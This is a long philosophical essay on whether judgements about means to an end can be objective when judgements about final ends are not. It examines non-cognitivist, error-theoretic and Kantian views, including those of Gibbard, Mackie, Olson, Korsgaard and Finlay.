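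Gibbard would find it hard to exempt judgements about means from his non-cognitivism, because he defines moral wrongness in terms of rationality. On his account, an action is wrong if it violates standards whose deliberate violation would normally make a person blameworthy. A person is blameworthy if it would be rational for her to feel guilty and for others to resent her. If calling something rational stated a fact, calling an action wrong would too, and his theory would no longer be non-cognitivist about morality. He could say that "rational" has different meanings when applied to resentment and to a means such as eating vegetables, but he would need a reason other than wanting to exempt judgements about means.

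Simon Blackburn, a leading expressivist, applies his account well beyond morality. Most non-cognitivists now treat normative judgements in general the same way, because many of the arguments that persuaded them about moral judgements work equally well elsewhere. On this view, "It would be irrational of Alice to refuse the vegetables" rests on a factual belief about the effects of eating vegetables, and otherwise expresses an attitude. Hampton objects in *Instrumental Reasoning and the Methodology of Science* (1998) that this leaves norms of reason with only psychological and social authority, but a non-cognitivist may be content with that.

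Evers, in *Streumer on non-cognitivism and reductivism about normative judgement*, tries to give judgements about means some objectivity without making them purely factual. His example is the judgement that if you want to become a doctor, you ought to study medicine. Even if this judgement expresses a recommendation, nearly everyone would call it incorrect if studying medicine were not a way to become a doctor, or were a significantly worse way than some alternative. People assume that others apply these standards too. That would explain why, when two people disagree about the means to the same end, we assume that at most one is correct.

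Evers admits that the agreement has limits. Two people can agree exactly on how easily a knife cuts bread but disagree about whether that is easy enough for a good knife, and he doubts that one of them must be wrong. We also do not treat judgements about means as conflicting when the speakers have different aims.

His proposal explains why people talk as though there were right answers about means. But a standard that everyone shares can still depend on everyone's attitudes. If everyone agreed that pain is bad in itself, judgements about that final end would be correct by a shared standard too. The difference between means and ends would then be that people happen to agree more about what makes a good means, which is a much weaker claim than the asymmetry thesis.

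### Arguments that mix means and ends

Ordinary reasoning moves between ends and means, as in this argument:

- If health is worth having, Alice ought to eat vegetables.
- Health is worth having.
- So Alice ought to eat vegetables.

The argument is plainly valid, but non-cognitivists have trouble explaining why. An argument is usually defined as valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and non-cognitivists deny that any of these three lines is true or false in the ordinary way. Jørgen Jørgensen raised a similar puzzle about commands in the 1930s. "Keep your promises" and "This is a promise of yours" seem to imply that you are to keep this promise, yet commands are neither true nor false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this Jørgensen's dilemma.

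Conditionals raise a further problem for non-cognitivists. On their view, someone who says "Health is worth having" expresses approval of health. Someone who says "If health is worth having, Alice ought to eat vegetables" expresses no such approval, and may even be hostile to health. If the words get their meaning from the approval, then "health is worth having" means different things in the two sentences. Inferring from them that Alice ought to eat vegetables would then be a mistake, like an argument that switches between two senses of "bank". Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. Writing the attitude into the conditional does not solve it, since "If hooray for health, then hooray for eating vegetables" makes no sense.

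The problem also affects Ayer's account of argument. He allowed that we can show a man that he must condemn a particular action to be consistent with his principles. But he thought logic was about propositions, and on his theory the man's principles aren't propositions.

One early reply, which Blackburn developed, is that the conditional expresses an attitude to a combination of attitudes. Whoever asserts the first line disapproves of valuing health without favouring Alice's eating vegetables. Someone who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion therefore has a combination of attitudes that they disapprove of. This is a fault, but it doesn't seem to be a contradiction. A smoker who disapproves of smoking also falls short of his own standards without contradicting himself.

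Gibbard's reply, which has become the model for most later ones, uses pairs, each made up of a way the world might be and a system of norms someone might accept. The content of a judgement is the set of pairs it rules out. The table applies this to Alice, assuming that only her health could give her a reason to eat vegetables. "If" stands for the conditional premise, "Health" for the premise that health is worth having, and "Ought" for the conclusion.

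| Do vegetables promote her health? | Norms | Ruled out by "If" | Ruled out by "Health" | Ruled out by "Ought" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Health is worth having; means required | no | no | no |
| Yes | Health is worth having; means optional | yes | no | yes |
| Yes | Health is not worth having | no | yes | yes |
| No | Health is worth having; means required | yes | no | yes |
| No | Health is worth having; means optional | yes | no | yes |
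| No | Health is not worth having | no | yes | yes |

A person who accepts both premises has ruled out every pair except the one in the top row. If she then denies that Alice ought to eat vegetables, she rules out that pair too, leaving no combination of factual belief and norms that she could hold. This is much closer to contradiction than the smoker's failing. "Health is worth having" also keeps the same meaning throughout, because it rules out the same pairs whether or not anyone asserts it.

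The table also shows that only one statement in the argument, "Vegetables promote Alice's health", is purely factual. It rules out the bottom three rows whatever the norms may be. Accepting the conditional means taking a stand on whether people must take the means to what is worth having. The conditional rules out the second row, in which vegetables do promote health but the norms make taking such means optional. It can still look like a neutral link between a means and an end, because one can accept it without caring about health.

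Gibbard still has to explain why accepting one norm is inconsistent with accepting another. Two beliefs are inconsistent when they cannot both be true. Stevenson's definition suggests that attitudes are inconsistent when they cannot both be satisfied, which works if one norm requires Alice to eat vegetables and another forbids it. It works less well if one norm requires her to eat them and another permits her to leave them, because she can comply with both by eating them, yet the norms surely conflict. The table relies on such conflicts without explaining them, and non-cognitivists have not agreed on an explanation.

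### Truth in judgements about ends

If some reply of this kind succeeds, judgements about ends behave in arguments much as factual statements do, and it is natural to call them true. Blackburn coined the name "quasi-realism" for the project of showing that people are entitled to talk this way even though moral judgements do not describe moral facts. Quasi-realists often use a deflationary view of truth, on which "It is true that health is worth having" adds nothing of substance to "Health is worth having", so anyone willing to say the second can also say the first. In this thin sense, a judgement about a final end can be true as easily as a factual statement can.

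Most people would say that torture would still be wrong if everybody approved of it. In a passage that Evers quotes, Blackburn treats such remarks as moral judgements, although they sound like claims that moral truth does not depend on our attitudes. We imagine a world in which people approve of torture, and we condemn the torture that goes on there. He thinks that there is no further question, to be asked from outside morality, about whether moral truths depend on minds. The same reasoning applies to other final ends. Bill can imagine losing all interest in his health and judge that it would still be worth having. He may then call his judgement objective in the ordinary sense, because in his view its truth does not depend on how he feels.

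Gibbard's and Blackburn's theories both weaken the thesis that judgements about means can be objective when judgements about final ends are not. Gibbard's includes an attitude in judgements about means, and Blackburn's quasi-realism lets people call judgements about ends true regardless of what anyone feels. A defender of the thesis therefore needs a stricter sense of "objective" than the one quasi-realism readily allows.

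Evers thinks we can ask whether a judgement is objective without asking a moral question. If we can understand the idea that some thoughts refer to things in the world, we can ask whether a given judgement does so. He also points out that it takes a lot of argument to persuade students, or even philosophers, that the remark about torture can *only* be a moral judgement. This seems right, and quasi-realists themselves need some such contrast to differ from realists. In this sense, the belief that vegetables promote health is objective, but on any non-cognitivist view the judgement that health is worth having is not.

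Non-cognitivists who take this line must explain why so many people think that there are right answers about ends. Evers suggests that attitudes themselves can produce this impression. He cites Nichols and Folds-Bennett (2003), who found that most young children regarded acts such as spitting in water before drinking it as disgusting "for real" and not just "for some". Fisher and colleagues (2017) found that people who argued to win were more inclined to think that an issue had an objectively correct answer than people who argued to learn. Evers calls the evidence limited, and a realist could accept all of it, since it would not show that the impression is mistaken.

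On the stricter sense of "objective", there is again an asymmetry, but it is between beliefs about causes and everything else. Ayer, Stevenson, Carnap, Reichenbach, Gibbard and Blackburn can all accept the thesis on the causal reading. Any of them could follow Finlay in translating "In order to be healthy, Alice ought to eat vegetables" into a claim about what is most likely to work. Only someone who is a non-cognitivist about morality and ultimate value, but not about rationality, can accept the thesis on the coherence reading. She would have to explain why persistent disagreement is evidence against there being facts about what is worth wanting but not against there being facts about what is irrational, since Alice's two friends disagree just as stubbornly. No non-cognitivist about final ends can accept the thesis on the unqualified reading if what Alice ought to do, full stop, depends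 on whether health is worth having. Gibbard can tell Alice, as a plain fact, that vegetables are her likeliest route to health. If he adds that she would be irrational to refuse them, he is expressing an attitude, as he would be if he told her that health is worth having.

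## How error theorists keep oughts about means and reject oughts about ends

Error theorists don't need to separate the attitude in a value judgement from the belief, because they treat the whole judgement as an untrue belief. But they have to explain why "Health is worth having" is untrue in a way that doesn't also count against the belief that Alice ought to eat vegetables in order to be healthy.

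The usual argument has two steps, which Murphy (2020), in *Why Epistemic Reductionism Won't Save the Moral Error Theorist*, calls conceptual and ontological. The conceptual step is that people who make moral judgements assume there are reasons that apply to everyone, whatever anyone wants. The ontological step is that no such reasons exist. Both steps are necessary. To show that nothing is sinful, for example, an atheist has to show both that there is no God and that "sinful" means something like "forbidden by God". If people use the word to mean only "shameful", his atheism doesn't undermine what they say.

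### What Mackie exempted

J. L. Mackie introduced the term "error theory" in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). The first chapter begins with the claim that there are no objective values. He meant "values" to include goodness as well as duty, so his thesis applies to final ends. Later in the book, he rejects John Stuart Mill's attempted proof of utilitarianism because it assumes that something is desirable in itself.

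Mackie used Kant's distinction between hypothetical and categorical oughts, and denied only that the categorical element in moral judgements is "objectively valid". On his account, a hypothetical ought rests on a causal relation, in which the action is the only or best available means to something the person wants. His denial therefore doesn't apply to oughts about means. An "if" in the sentence doesn't make an ought hypothetical. "If you promised to come, you ought to come" is hypothetical if the unstated reason is that you want people to trust you next time, and categorical if you ought to come whether or not you have any such want.

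The phrase "objectively valid" has puzzled Mackie's readers. Paul Grice complained in a lecture, reproduced in the blog post *Grice e Juvalta* (2025), that the language of the passage was not wholly clear. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's arguments for the moral error theory*, the error theorist Richard Joyce looks for an answer in what Mackie wrote about institutions such as chess and promising, whose rules can apply to people whatever they want. Mackie even allowed that a stranger's agony gives a passer-by some reason to help, whether or not the passer-by cares. But he thought that a shared human practice makes this true, and that logic commits nobody to joining the practice. So he exempted from his error theory oughts that depend on institutions as well as those that depend on a person's ends, and rejected only requirements that supposedly hold whatever people want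 and whatever practices they have.

His main argument against such requirements is the argument from queerness. They would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and people would need a special faculty to detect them. His examples were Plato's Form of the Good, which would make anyone who understood it pursue what is good, and the eighteenth-century philosopher Samuel Clarke's view that a situation can have a demand for a certain action built into it. Joyce points out that the objection about a special faculty depends on the one about strangeness, because only a strange property would need a strange faculty.

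Judgements about means don't face a comparable objection. Vegetables affect people's health and Alice wants to be healthy, and neither fact is strange in Mackie's sense. Mackie also argued from moral disagreement. He thought people were more likely to approve of monogamy because their society practises it than because their society has detected a moral fact that another has missed. Doctors disagreed about bloodletting too, but the better explanation for their disagreement is that they had poor evidence about a real effect.

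### Joyce's gladiator

In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), Joyce gives institutions less weight than Mackie did. He imagines Celadus, a man forced to fight as a gladiator. The rules of the arena forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes, and they apply to Celadus even though he loathes being a gladiator. But if throwing sand would save his life, he has no reason to obey them. Joyce thinks people see moral rules differently. When they tell a murderer that he ought not to kill, they mean that he has a reason not to, and they would not accept that he can ignore the rule as Celadus can ignore his. According to Joyce, they are wrong to think that the murderer must have such a reason.

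Celadus does have a reason to throw the sand, since he wants to live. Joyce ties a person's reasons to what she would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly, so someone about to drink petrol she mistakes for gin has a reason to put the glass down. In the encyclopedia, he says a speaker should withdraw "Go to bed now", like the bystander's advice to Max, if going to bed would serve none of the hearer's desires. But a man cannot get anyone to withdraw "Don't murder children" by explaining that he enjoys murdering them.

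One may ask why wanting to live gives Celadus a reason to throw sand when the rules of the arena give him no reason not to. Throwing sand meets the standard of serving his ends but violates the standard set by the rules. Joyce answers that nobody can step outside practical reason as one can step outside an institution, because a person who asks "Why should I care what I have reason to do?" is already asking for a reason. This shows that the questioner cannot do without reasons, but not that these must be reasons to serve one's own ends. Someone who believes that certain things are worth doing whatever one wants could give a doubter the same answer.

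### A smoker at the chessboard

Jonas Olson separates the oughts that error theorists can keep from those they reject by asking whether we can explain what it is for something to be a reason without using normative terms such as "ought" or "counts in favour". In *The Metaphysics of Reasons*, he says that reasons themselves are mostly unmysterious. If I have a headache, that ordinary fact is a reason for you to offer me an aspirin. It is harder to explain what it is for the headache to *count in favour* of offering the aspirin.

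When people say that a chess player has a reason to move a pawn in a certain way, Olson thinks they normally mean that the rules and aims of chess make this the correct move. According to Murphy, Olson treats reasons that depend on what a person wants in the same way, reducing them to facts about her desires and how to satisfy them. Reasons that we can explain in such terms are reducible. A reason is irreducible if it simply counts in favour of an act and we cannot explain it in those terms.

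Suppose Bill is smoking while he plays chess in a café. He wants to live to see his grandchildren grow up. His smoke is making it hard for a child with asthma at the next table to breathe.

| Bill's reason | Explanation without normative terms | Olson's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Not to move his rook diagonally | The move would break the rules of chess | Reducible, so it can exist |
| To put out the cigarette, for the sake of seeing his grandchildren grow up | He wants to see this, and putting it out makes it likelier | Reducible, so it can exist |
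| To put out the cigarette, for the child's sake | None | Irreducible, so it does not exist |

"The smoke is hurting the child" states the fact that is supposed to be the third reason without using any normative terms, but it doesn't explain what makes that fact a reason. We could add that Bill dislikes hurting children or that the café bans smoking, but most people think he would have the reason even if neither were true. Rowland (2020), in *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory*, gives the example of a child drowning in a pond, whom you seem to have a strong reason to save even if you don't want to and your society doesn't require it.

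The test depends on what a claim means, so an error theorist can reject one remark about smoking and accept another. Murphy imagines a smoker who hears that smoking yellows his teeth and replies that he doesn't care. His adviser answers that he still shouldn't smoke. She seems to mean more than that stopping would get him something he wants, as does the speaker who keeps telling Grover to brush his teeth. Murphy suggests that reasons of prudence may therefore be irreducible too. If so, an error theorist has to reject much ordinary health advice, but can still accept advice that depends on the hearer wanting to be healthy, which is the kind the asymmetry thesis was meant to protect.

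The error theory works only if moral claims differ in kind from claims about means. Finlay denies that they do, and analyses both in terms of what makes an end more likely. Olson compares "It is bad manners to eat peas with a spoon" with "It is morally wrong to cheat on your tax declaration". On Finlay's account, both are relative to ends, and the second has more force because people care more about moral ends. Olson objects that someone indifferent to those ends could then dismiss the remark about tax as easily as the remark about peas. Finlay can reply that people do dismiss both easily, and that others are just less tolerant of the dismissal when it concerns tax. But Finlay concedes that speakers do not ordinarily take their oughts to be relative to ends. This helps Olson, whose claim is about what speakers take themselves to mean.

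### An error theory about everything normative

Rowland quotes Joyce and Simon Kirchin as saying that moral error theorists typically find something especially wrong with morality and do not doubt normativity in general. Bart Streumer is an exception, since in *Unbelievable Errors* (2017) he defends an error theory about all normative judgements, including those about reasons for belief.

Streumer's argument applies to all normative properties, not only moral ones. Two situations cannot differ in what people ought to do unless they also differ in some descriptive respect. He argues from this that normative properties, if there were any, would be identical to descriptive ones. He then argues that they could not be, and concludes that there are none. He admits that nobody can fully believe this theory, because he thinks that believing something involves thinking there is a reason to believe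 it, and the theory implies that there is no such reason.

Under a global error theory, "Vegetables are Alice's likeliest route to health" remains true because it is a descriptive judgement. "Alice's wanting to be healthy counts in favour of eating vegetables" is untrue if "counts in favour" is normative, and "Alice is irrational to refuse them" is untrue if it means that she violates a requirement she ought to obey. "Alice should eat vegetables" clearly remains true only on its causal reading.

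One can reach a similar result without accepting Streumer's argument. Murphy notes that Matt Bedke takes reasons that depend on desires to be irreducibly normative. If he is right, Olson's own test rules them out. Korsgaard and Hampton similarly hold that the requirement to take the means to one's ends has an authority that does not come from any desire.

### Reasons for belief

A popular objection to error theory is that the argument against moral reasons works equally well against reasons for belief. Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument, and Murphy gives a version that runs roughly as follows:

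- If the arguments for moral error theory succeed, similar arguments show that there are no reasons for belief.
- There are reasons for belief.
- So the arguments for moral error theory fail.

The first premise is plausible because people talk about evidence much as they talk about morality. If a departure board shows a train leaving at 8.25, a traveller seems to have a reason to believe it, whatever he would like to believe. Murphy also imagines someone who, when told that the evidence favours the theory of evolution, replies that he doesn't care about evidence. Most people would say that he should believe the theory anyway, just as they would tell a liar who doesn't care about morality that he still shouldn't have lied.

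Even if the objection succeeds, judgements about means can still be true. Vegetables promote health whether or not anyone has a reason to believe it. But an error theorist who gave up reasons for belief could no longer say that anyone *ought* to believe this rather than a superstition about charms.

According to Murphy, Olson accepted this result in 2014 and argued that it was less bad than it sounds. In 2018 he proposed instead that reasons for belief are reducible. Just as a heart has the function of pumping blood, our capacity to form beliefs has the function of helping us get around by giving us correct information. Evidence is a reason for a belief in the sense that a belief based on it would be well formed, as it ought *functionally* to be. This is no stranger than saying that a heart ought to pump. It leaves open whether anyone has a reason to make sure that beliefs or hearts fulfil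 their functions.

Murphy replies that Olson's objection to Finlay now applies to Olson. "It is irrational to believe that Tony Blair is an alien" also has more force than the remark about peas. If the Blair sentence only compared a belief with a standard of good functioning, a person who didn't care about that standard could dismiss it. He might say he will give up believing and take up "shmelieving", a similar activity with no truth norm. Murphy also objects that moral judgements may have a function too, such as helping people to cooperate. "You ought to keep your promises" might then reduce to a claim about that function, and moral judgements would escape the error theory.

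Olson anticipated the suggestion about cooperation and answered that the function of moral judgements might support a view about reasons for *making* such judgements, but that it is unclear how it could support one about reasons for acting. This seems a fair reply, since the judgement that we should keep promises could do its job well even if we had no reason to keep them. Murphy's first objection is harder to answer. If the force with which people speak is evidence that moral claims are about irreducible reasons, it should also be evidence that claims of irrationality are, and Olson cannot use it selectively.

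Christopher Cowie has proposed a simpler reduction, to relations of evidential support. On this view, the departure board is a reason to believe that the train leaves at 8.25 in the sense that it makes this likely. The relation holds whether or not the traveller cares about evidence, which explains why his indifference seems irrelevant. Whether he ought to form the belief is a separate question, and the answer may depend on whether he wants to catch the train. This fits what people say about trivial truths. Someone waiting on the platform has excellent evidence about how many bricks are in the opposite wall, but few would say that he ought to form a belief about it. Murphy concedes that trivial truths may be an exception to the pattern, but only an exception. Cowie still has to explain why people insist that the man who doesn't care about evidence *should* believe in evolution. But his proposal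 gives a defender of the asymmetry thesis the facts she most needs, those about which means the evidence favours.

Rowland responds by narrowing the error theory. Suppose a man is standing on Beth's foot. He has one reason to move because pain is bad, and another because Beth has the authority to demand that he move. Rowland argues that moral right and wrong require irreducible reasons of the second kind, which depend on someone's authority to make demands, and that only these reasons don't exist. Reasons for belief survive, because our reason to believe that dinosaurs existed doesn't depend on anyone's authority to demand it. But the man's first reason, that pain is bad, may survive too. The narrower theory doesn't support the asymmetry thesis, because it allows that freedom from pain is worth wanting whatever anyone feels.

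### Whether Mackie was an error theorist

Several recent writers argue that Mackie did not think all moral judgements were untrue. In *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, Berker (2019) counts forty-six places in the chapter where Mackie says there are no objective values, and none where he says there are no *moral* values. Mackie also called his view "moral subjectivism", and he spent the second half of the book arguing about right and wrong, which would make little sense if he thought all moral judgements were untrue. Berker concludes that Mackie thought moral values exist but depend on people's concerns, and that the only error is taking them to be objective.

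Moberger (2017), in *Not Just Errors*, reaches a related conclusion from Mackie's hedging. Mackie wrote that "many" moral judgements contain a categorical element and that "most people" claim objectivity for theirs, which suggests that some moral judgements are free of the error. But Mackie also called himself a moral sceptic, and he wrote that one way of putting his thesis is that value statements cannot be true or false. He immediately warned that this could mislead, because graders of apples and judges at sheepdog trials can get things right relative to agreed standards. Lossau, in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, thinks that Mackie did not need to decide whether all moral statements are untrue. This may be the safest conclusion, since Mackie raised the question and never directly answered it.

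The dispute matters here because it changes what Mackie's exemption covers. Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, points to Mackie's account of "ought", on which saying that someone ought to do something means roughly that a requirement, clear from the context, calls for it. Alice's desire for health can set the requirement, but so can an institution, and Mackie regarded morality as an institution. "You ought to keep your promise" can then be true in much the same way as "Alice ought to eat vegetables". The exemption then extends beyond judgements about means to any judgement that is relative to what people want or to what their practices require, including judgements about what to value for its own sake.

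This does not make judgements about final ends objective in the sense the asymmetry thesis denies. If Bill says that his community's morality treats honesty as good in itself, he may be stating a fact, but he isn't yet judging that honesty is worth wanting. On Ridge's reading, someone who makes the judgement as a participant in that morality also has an attitude, which is to endorse what the morality requires. But if Finlay is right, advice about means also combines a fact with an attitude.

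### Reducible or normative

An error theorist who keeps oughts about means still has to decide whether they are normative. The blog post *hypothetical imperatives* (2010) discusses the claim that if you want to torture children, you should volunteer as a babysitter. Someone with this desire can disregard the advice because the desire is misguided. The post concludes that such imperatives have normative force only if the desire itself has authority. A defender of objective final ends can accept this conclusion and say that Alice's desire for health has authority and the torturer's does not. Mackie cannot say that Alice's desire has authority if this means that health is worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants.

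He could say that every desire, however bad, gives its owner some reason to satisfy it. But if that reason is irreducible, it involves the same relation that was the problem in the café example. Bill's wish to see his grandchildren grow up and the child's difficulty in breathing are both ordinary facts. If it is mysterious how the child's difficulty could count in favour of putting out the cigarette, it is just as mysterious how Bill's wish could. Ridge argues that Mackie can keep his surviving reasons normative in some sense, given his assumptions about what it is to be rational. An error theorist who accepts this solution must explain rationality without relying on the kind of requirement she rejects.

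Olson avoids the problem by saying that Bill's reason is just the fact that putting out the cigarette makes something he wants more likely. This keeps the judgement objective and is the more consistent choice for someone who finds irreducible reasons unbelievable. But Bill might accept that fact, still want above all to see his grandchildren grow up, and light another cigarette. On Olson's account, telling him that he has a reason to stop would only repeat what he already accepts.

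## Whether the requirement to take the means needs an authority of its own

Bill wants above all to see his grandchildren grow up, but he lights another cigarette. Many people would say he is going wrong even if he has all his facts right. He seems to be breaking what philosophers call the instrumental norm, a general requirement to take the means to one's ends or give the ends up. If this norm applies to Bill whatever he wants, then someone who relies on it to defend the asymmetry thesis has accepted the kind of requirement that sceptics find incredible in morality.

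### Narrow and wide forms

The norm has a narrow form, on which you ought to take the means if you will an end, and a wide form, on which you ought either to take the means or to give up the end. "Willing" here means something like intending, and the norm covers only means the person believes necessary. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* adds similar limits, so that people are not at fault for neglecting means they do not know about, or for passing over one good method when they are using another just as good.

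Suppose a man intends to kill his business rival and believes he can do it only with a gun. On the narrow form, he ought to intend to use a gun, so deciding on murder would have given him an obligation to arm himself. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping. On the wide form, he can comply by abandoning the murder, which he should do anyway. Finlay's *Against All Reason?* gives a more innocent case. A man has decided to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, and discovers that he can get one only by stealing it. He should obviously think of another present, but on the narrow form he ought to steal the ring for as long as he keeps his original plan.

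The wide form also has difficulties. If the would-be murderer is so obsessed that he cannot give up his end, he can comply only by using the gun. He then ought to use the gun after all, if people ought to do whatever is necessary to do what they ought to do. One can deny this principle, but it is plausible in most other cases.

### The argument that one categorical ought lets in others

In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), Hampton argued that we cannot understand reasons to take means without appealing to objective authority. Her challenge to the asymmetry thesis runs roughly as follows:

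1. Anyone who wills an end ought to take the means or give up the end.
2. This "ought" applies to people whatever they want.
3. An "ought" that applies to people whatever they want is categorical.
4. So there is at least one categorical ought.
5. The usual ground for doubting judgements about final ends is that they involve categorical oughts, which nobody should believe in.
6. So anyone who accepts the instrumental norm needs a different ground for doubting judgements about final ends.

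The second premise is compatible with the fact that Alice has to eat vegetables only because she wants to be healthy, since her wants determine the particular instruction but not the norm behind it. Similarly, a rule that travellers must obey the laws of the country they are in applies to all travellers, although it requires different things of them in France and in Japan. Schroeder makes a related point about Kant. If categorical imperatives are hard to explain because they apply to every rational agent, the general norm behind hypothetical imperatives should be just as hard to explain, because it does too. This is especially clear in the wide form of the norm, which doesn't begin with "if you will an end". Widening the norm solves the problem of the murderer, but it also makes the norm look more like the moral requirements that the sceptic rejects.

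A follower of Hume might trace the norm to a desire to take the means to one's ends, which evolution has perhaps given everyone. But the norm would still seem to apply to someone who lacked this desire. Hampton also argued that an "ought" is not itself a desire, even if it depends on one. If we say that Alice eats vegetables because of the authority of the "ought", we are explaining her action just as Kantians explain moral action.

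The argument removes one reason for denying that anything is worth wanting for its own sake, but it doesn't show that anything is. A sceptic could still rely on moral disagreement, for example. The argument is most damaging to error theorists such as Joyce, who object to categorical oughts as such. A non-cognitivist like Gibbard can accept the norm as an attitude he takes towards everyone's choices, but then he is treating it exactly as he treats moral judgements.

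### Someone who never takes the means

James Dreier gave an example that shows how odd it would be to base the norm on a desire. Alice wants to be healthy and knows that this requires eating vegetables, but she is not moved to eat them, because nothing she learns about means affects what she intends. A friend tries to help by giving her a further desire, to do whatever will get her what she wants. This doesn't help, because eating vegetables is a means to satisfying the new desire too, and learning about means still doesn't affect what she intends.

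The case is modelled on a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise still refuses to draw the conclusion, and more premises of this kind will never make him, because he lacks a disposition to infer and no belief can replace it. Dreier thinks that, similarly, no reason could move Alice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that accepting instrumental rationality is a condition of responding to practical reasons at all, and that all ultimate reasons are therefore instrumental.

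If Dreier is right, the sceptic has the new ground that Hampton demanded, because people can deliberate without accepting that they ought to keep promises, but not without any tendency to take the means to their ends. As the encyclopedia points out, it doesn't follow that all reasons are instrumental. We may need a disposition to infer in order to respond to evidence, but that doesn't show that all evidence is about inference. Dreier's argument also doesn't show that anyone *ought* to have the tendency to take means, just as needing eyes to respond to colours doesn't show that blind people are violating a requirement.

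### Whether required means need required ends

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (2008, first published 1997) goes further than Hampton and argues that nobody can be required to take means unless some ends are themselves required. If she is right, then on any reading of the asymmetry thesis that includes a requirement, the positive half can be true only if the negative half is false.

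Korsgaard starts from the idea that a norm can guide people only if they can fail to follow it. Suppose a person's end is whatever she most wants, and we judge what she most wants by what she does. Bill then shows that smoking was his end when he lights a cigarette, and nobody can fail to pursue her ends. To criticise Bill, we have to say that he *really* wants to see his grandchildren grow up, and that he ought to pursue this instead of smoking. But that is a claim about which end he ought to pursue, so in Korsgaard's view it goes beyond a requirement about means.

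In a later lecture, *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) distinguishes being irrational from making a mistake, such as taking white vinegar for vodka. If people always took the means as soon as they understood what would work, "You really ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would only be a prediction that you would go if you understood the facts. Korsgaard objects that this is not a recommendation. Finlay's example of an usher who gets people to use an exit by telling them where it is suggests that people can recommend an action by stating facts. But the usher relies on everyone's wanting to get out, and Korsgaard is asking what to say to someone who wants to get out and knows where the exit is, but still stays in her seat.

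Even if Bill ought to pursue what he really wants, it doesn't follow that there is anything everyone ought to want. The requirement is to stick to one's most important ends, whatever they are, and it would apply equally to a man who lived for stamp collecting. This makes it categorical, as Hampton argued, but it doesn't require anyone to have any particular end.

Korsgaard also argues from what it takes to be an agent. Someone who always gave in to fear or laziness would never really will anything. Her impulses would move her in turn, with no self in charge of them. The encyclopedia replies that this gives Bill no reason to put out *this* cigarette, since one lapse will not destroy him as an agent. Finlay adds that someone could reasonably ask what is so bad about losing this kind of self, which Buddhism teaches people to see through. If the answer is that we ought to preserve it, that principle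 is less obvious than the one it is meant to support. Wallace (2001) also argues that attempts to show that agency presupposes a commitment to normative principles fail. Korsgaard may be right that people have to take the means to their ends fairly often to count as having ends, but this doesn't establish the stronger claim that there must be required ends.

### Finlay's denial that there is a norm

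Finlay escapes Hampton's argument by rejecting its first premise. He thinks a requirement of pure reason would have to pass two tests. People must be able to violate it, because otherwise it could not guide anyone. It must also be so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it, because it is supposed to come from reason alone. He argues that no version of the requirement to take the means passes both.

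Finlay first considers versions of the norm that are easy to violate. On one version, people must take the means to whatever they desire or stop desiring it. Someone who longs for world peace, but believes that only killing half the world's population would achieve it, would then have to start killing or stop longing for peace. Neither is a reasonable demand, so the norm should apply only to what people intend. Nor should it require them to carry out the means, since a man who tries to but trips because his shoelaces are tied together isn't irrational. Finlay therefore arrives at a version on which people ought to intend the means or stop intending the end, and this version does seem beyond challenge.

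But Finlay thinks no one can violate that version. On his view, to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, and therefore to intend whatever means are necessary. Suppose someone wants to spot the kitten on the floor before he treads on it in the dark, and believes he must turn on the light to do so. One might object that intending to see the kitten doesn't amount to intending to turn on the light, since he also knows that the light will startle the fish and doesn't intend that. Finlay answers that an intention directs a person's efforts. As long as the person believes he needs the light to see the kitten, his efforts to see it must aim at turning on the light, but they need not aim at startling the fish.

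Apparent violations must then have another explanation. A smoker who has resolved to quit may light up because he thinks he can still quit tomorrow, in which case he doesn't believe that refusing this cigarette is necessary. If he had resolved never to smoke again, he has dropped that resolution by lighting up, though he may still wish he hadn't. Korsgaard mentions a woman who has resolved to ride a roller coaster but walks away in terror. According to Finlay, she no longer intends to ride it. He explains the ordinary use of "irrational" by a clash between stable and fleeting desires. A football player who commits a foul in a rage and loses his team the match is irrational because the rage overrides something he steadily wants.

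This explanation fits Bill well, but other cases are harder. The encyclopedia describes John Broome's example of a man in a burning hotel. The man intends to live and knows that he can escape only through the window, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. Finlay has to say that the man doesn't intend to live. That may be true of him, but it is less plausible of people who forget what they intend. A woman who means to post a letter can walk past the postbox while thinking about something else, without giving up her intention. Finlay calls such lapses failures of memory, or denies that the person has the intention at that moment. He also argues that even if this version passed both tests, we could explain what people say about means without supposing that there are any commands of reason.

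Finlay makes a larger concession in a footnote, where he allows that it may be irrational to choose a worse means over a better one for no good reason. His argument covers only *necessary* means. Suppose Alice knows that ointment A clears a rash far more often than ointment B, has nothing against A, and uses B. She intends to clear her rash and is trying to do so, so his argument doesn't show that her choice is impossible, yet it looks like a fault. Finlay says he would extend the argument to such cases, but he doesn't do so there, and they are more typical of everyday choices than the burning hotel case is.

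### Hubin's groundless norm

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, keeps the norm but denies that it needs any authority of its own. He first answers the charge that a Humean norm can't guide anyone because nobody could break it. He compares a norm of that kind to the commands of the king in *The Little Prince*, who boasts that even the sun obeys him but waits until sunset to order it to set. But a Humean norm can be broken. Suppose Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and tries to keep the peace because she thinks this will lead to one, when in fact she will only get it by standing up for herself. The norm can require Amelia to change her behaviour, because her ends are the things she values in themselves, not the things she is currently doing or aiming at.

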